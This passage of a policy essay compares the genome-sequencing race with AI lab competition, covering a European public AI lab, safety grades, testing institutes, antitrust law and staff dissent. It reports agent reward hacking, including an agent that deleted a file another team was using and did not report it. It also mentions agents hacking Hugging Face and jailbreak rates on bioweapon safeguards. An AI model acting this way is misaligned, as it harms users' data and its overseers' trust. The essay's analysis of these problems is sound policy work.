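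EFAI intends to do frontier research, but on a much smaller scale than the leading companies. Its 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimated that a European project would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each unit contains two GPUs, so EFAI would have roughly 3 percent of the 400,000 GPUs needed, and an even smaller share of the computing power if the public machines use older chips.

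The budgets are just as far apart. The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion over 13 years. Coral counts $3.8 billion from Congress, but she starts in 1988, two years before the project officially began. Either figure is well above the roughly $1.3 billion that Celera got from its backer and shareholders. In AI, the companies have the larger budgets. OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras alone is nearly 20 times EFAI's starting budget. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that a serious competitor would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Its average yearly cost would be more than 40 times what Congress spent on the genome in an average year, before adjusting for inflation.

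The spending would also have to continue. The human genome has an end, and once the public centres had published it, Celera had almost nothing left to sell. AI companies keep replacing their models, so a free public model that was a year behind would compete with products they had already replaced, and customers would keep paying for the newest ones. Coral concedes that AI has no "neat endpoint" like the genome's.

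### Showing that a safeguard is practical

A public lab can show that a precaution works without winning the race. Sulston's and Waterston's centres were posting unfinished sequence before anyone required it, which made it harder for other centres to argue that rapid release was impossible. When Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, one of its reasons was that nobody yet knew how to protect a model from the most capable state attackers. A public lab that developed and published a way to do this would remove that excuse.

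Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, which gives a publicly funded lab some influence over it. But Anthropic could argue that a small public lab is not a competitor, or that a method tested on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

This favours a public lab that works on safeguards instead of trying to match every new model. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He writes that most plans for an international project treat all frontier AI alike, and that it would be better to speed up the helpful capabilities and leave the dangerous ones for later. A lab of EFAI's size could do that, but its founders emphasise European talent, technological sovereignty and new companies more than safety.

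### A job outside the companies

A public lab could also employ researchers who think their company is moving too fast. Researchers who can leave without giving up frontier research can object more easily, and a company that expects to lose good staff has a reason to listen. EFAI says it wants leading AI researchers to stay in Europe, but it is competing for them on pay and prestige rather than offering a refuge to people worried about safety.

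The genome race provides little evidence that a public rival would draw staff away from private labs. In its best-known move, Venter left the publicly funded NIH and took Mark Adams with him. The public centres did give scientists who disliked Celera's terms a place to work with first-rate machines, but EFAI may struggle to offer the equivalent. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models will find few of them at a lab with a thirtieth of the necessary chips. Cautious staff might also do more good by staying at the labs where the dangerous decisions are made.

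### One more competitor in the race

The third possibility is that a public lab makes the race worse. At the close of the conference where EFAI launched, French President Emmanuel Macron said "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He was speaking about European technology in general, but a lab whose funders talk like this will find it hard to explain a pause.

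Even scientists who were strongly committed to their principles changed their methods when a rival appeared. After Celera's announcement, the Human Genome Project kept releasing data daily, because publishing quickly helped it compete, but it switched to producing a rough draft and postponed the slow work of finding and correcting errors.

In AI, safety testing is the slow work. A public lab under pressure to show results would probably keep the principles that helped it, such as openness, and shorten the tests. The genome scientists were able to replace their draft with a far more accurate sequence by 2003, but a lab that publishes a model's weights too early can't get them back.

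Suppliers gain from a race no matter who wins. Perkin-Elmer sold sequencing machines to the public centres while it was funding Celera. AMD, one of EFAI's founding private partners, makes AI chips and can also sell them to EFAI's competitors. CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, lists purely public funding among the reasons for CERN's success, because it keeps private interests out of decisions (Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*). EFAI has already departed from that model, since private partners have promised it €800 million over five years.

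The evidence that a publicly funded rival would become another competitor in the race is stronger than the evidence for the other two effects, because this has happened before and Europe's leaders are openly asking for it. A merged project would avoid adding a competitor, but no government has started one.

### Open-weight models

Companies such as China's DeepSeek and Moonshot already give AI models away by publishing the weights. The best of these models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Commercially, these companies resemble the public genome project more closely than EFAI does, because they limit how long other labs can charge for a given level of ability.

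Downloadable models do much less for restraint, because somebody who runs one on their own computers can leave out the separate software that a company like Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, and can retrain the model to stop refusing them.

A free model can also weaken the commitments of companies that keep their models closed. A high-risk open-weight release could trigger OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals, and one from a frontier developer could free Anthropic from its duty to match careful competitors. In genomics, a free rival made Celera's restrictions pointless, which was good for science, but the same pressure on safety restrictions would be bad for everyone.

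One benefit of open-weight models is that outside researchers can test new safeguards on them without a company's permission. But companies often publish weights because they are behind, as Merck was with gene tags. A developer that took the lead might start charging.

### Public testers that don't compete

A government can also learn what companies are building by testing their models, without building its own. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. In late 2024 the two bodies tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement.

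Testing is far cheaper than competing because somebody else has paid to train the model. A tester also has no product to launch, so it loses nothing by being slow or finding problems. Testing institutes focus on risk and don't build public AI. That narrow focus is an advantage in keeping companies to their safety promises, though Coral called the institutes too limited because of it.

Public testers could fix two weaknesses in the companies' current policies. Each company now decides for itself whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and an outside tester could decide instead. Companies also can't see how careful their competitors are, which makes Anthropic's promise to match them hard to apply. An institute that had tested every company's models could provide the missing evidence, if the companies let it share what it found.

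But the institutes depend on access that companies have mostly given voluntarily, and a company whose model does badly in a test can still release it and sell it to anyone. A DNA supplier that fails to get certified, by contrast, will lose its federally funded American customers. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that weak enforcement holds back AI safety more than a shortage of research does. It recommends first an international agreement on forbidden risks, then an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

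## Could reputation, peers and staff hold AI labs to their word?

A company can release a model that did badly in a public test, so the result matters only if it reaches someone whose good opinion the company needs. The genome centres needed each other's good opinion. A small group of delegates met every year and compared what each centre had promised with what it had released, a practice Elbert Branscomb called "punishment by public humiliation".

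The delegates checked quality as well as quantity. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, they agreed in 1997 that centres would swap raw data, reassemble each other's sequence and look for discrepancies. They also planned to send the same data to two centres at once, hoping they would compete to find errors. Exclusion was the last resort. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust recalled that if a laboratory refused to cooperate, the big centres "would just roll over them". The warning letters to Germany and Japan had force because scientists in both countries wanted to stay in the project.

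Celera had much less to fear from other scientists' disapproval, because its customers and shareholders did not share the scientists' belief in open data. Myriad also endured years of criticism from professional societies before it resumed sharing its data.

AI companies fall somewhere in between. Only a few are at the frontier, and many of their staff care about safety and know people at rival firms. But the companies don't meet each year to compare one agreed figure, and they can't expel a competitor from the market.

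### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly AI Safety Index is the closest equivalent to the Bermuda comparison. It uses 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whistleblower protection, military work, scores on public tests of safety, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions. It also gives the latest grade for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

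| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

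Bad grades do not appear to have embarrassed most companies into improving. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got lower grades and only Meta got a higher one. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, which may explain some of the falls. But companies did no better on existential safety, which had no new indicators. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible in that area, and seven months later all three got an F.

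Meta's improvement is the best evidence that the index has an effect, though legal deadlines probably had more to do with it than Meta's failing grade did. Meta received that grade in the first edition in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes *IEEE Spectrum*. It has since published a safety framework and expanded it. But Meta had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, and the institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached.

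The grades make it easy for a journalist or a senator to ask a company why it did worse than its rivals, although Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said of the 2024 edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody". They don't seem to have persuaded any company to accept a costly delay. The panel asked Anthropic to restore its old commitment to pause, and Anthropic has not done so.

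### A safety framework that never appeared

Z.ai's missing framework is a simple test of whether public criticism works, because anyone can see whether the document exists. In May 2024 the company, then called Zhipu AI, agreed in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. The institute gave it a D+ or lower that year and a D in December 2025. Z.ai took part in the 2026 survey, so it presumably knew about the criticism. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, it had still not published a framework, and its grade had fallen to a D-.

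The reviewers said that relying entirely on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". Z.ai might answer that it only has to satisfy Chinese regulators. It would probably lose few customers in China over a poor grade from an American institute. The other Seoul signatories had not agreed on any penalty for missing the deadline.

Criticism may have worked better on xAI, which published a framework, but the framework didn't tie test results to release decisions. A company can satisfy critics who ask for a document without changing how it decides what to release. When the Midas Project complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had left out promised risk assessments, the group could at least cite a California law that allows fines.

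### A tracker of cheating by AI agents

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers themselves. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The startup runs the same tests on every company's models and publishes all the results.

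One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results:

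| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A cheating rate depends less on a panel's judgement than a letter grade does, so it is closer to the Bermuda count. Outsiders still have to trust Gray Swan to some extent, because it keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. By contrast, anyone could count the letters a sequencing centre had posted.

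The tracker is too new for any company to have changed a model because of it. But it has a good chance of influencing developers, because their customers have a reason to read it. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that deletes their files, and they can switch to a model that cheats less often.

That reason is weaker for other results on the same site. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. A bank would gain almost nothing from choosing the safer model, since the victims of an attack would be other people. If reputation works mainly through customers, cheating rates should fall faster than the rates for biological weapons. Gray Swan plans to test each new release, so its 2027 figures should give some indication of whether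 this is happening.

### What 1,200 employees asked for

Staff see more than customers do, and companies can't easily replace their best researchers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them.

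The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to slow down, and said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from doing so alone. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, and that the labs wanted a neutral body to verify that everyone had slowed down.

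The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that their reasons for signing varied. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

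The statement put little pressure on employers because many of them agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Nobody threatened to resign or refuse work if their company kept racing. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training its models that summer, but he attributed this to the Hugging Face breach.

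### Why seeing a rival's conduct matters

Axios uses the comparison of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose companies A and B are each about to train a risky model and can either delay or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

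| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B delays, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by delaying. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by delaying. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

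Seeing what B is doing can help A if they choose between racing and delaying with every new model, but not if they choose only once. Suppose there are five models, neither company knows which will be the last, and B will delay until it learns that A has raced, then always race after that.

- If A always delays, it gets 3 each time, or 15 in total.
- If A always races and B finds out after the first model, A gets 5 once and 1 four times, or 9 in total.
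- If A always races and B finds out only after the fourth model, A gets 5 four times and 1 once, or 21 in total.

So A's best choice is to delay if B would quickly notice it racing, and to race if it can hide this for long enough. The Bermuda centres could see each other's output every day, but an AI company can train a model for months before outsiders learn anything about it.

The table may also overstate how much companies want to race. If A fears a disaster from its own model, racing alone might be worth only 2 to it. A would then prefer to delay whenever B did, and would need only good evidence that B was delaying. This fits Demis Hassabis's statement at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else agreed to one.

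Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed having the option to pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that their offers depend on several companies and countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and don't define what would start or end the pause. A company gives up very little by making such an offer, so the offer is weak evidence of what the company would do if its rivals accepted.

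### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to delay could also break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back products can look like a cartel. The treaty behind EU competition law lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits, although it allows exceptions.

Even a good safety argument might not legally protect an agreement among AI companies to stop racing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors could not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

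Competitors take much less legal risk when they jointly ask the government for a rule, as the July statement did, because US antitrust law generally protects such requests. Acting before the government does, as Schulman prefers, is riskier if it means agreeing on when to release models. Companies could reduce the risk by limiting themselves to shared testing methods, or by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption.

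Antitrust law is still a poor excuse for doing nothing, because a company can decide on its own to delay a model and publish evidence that it has done so.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff who talk to outside evaluators or people at other labs can help companies check on each other. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three such researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to several of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

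OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company gave no further details.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni's work on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable involved other companies. The letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term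 interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about confidential information, and someone can break those rules with good intentions. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who was right. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal before the firings. If so, OpenAI's remaining staff will probably be more cautious about telling an evaluator something the company would rather keep quiet.

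The Future of Life Institute found a similar problem at Meta. It rated the company's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.
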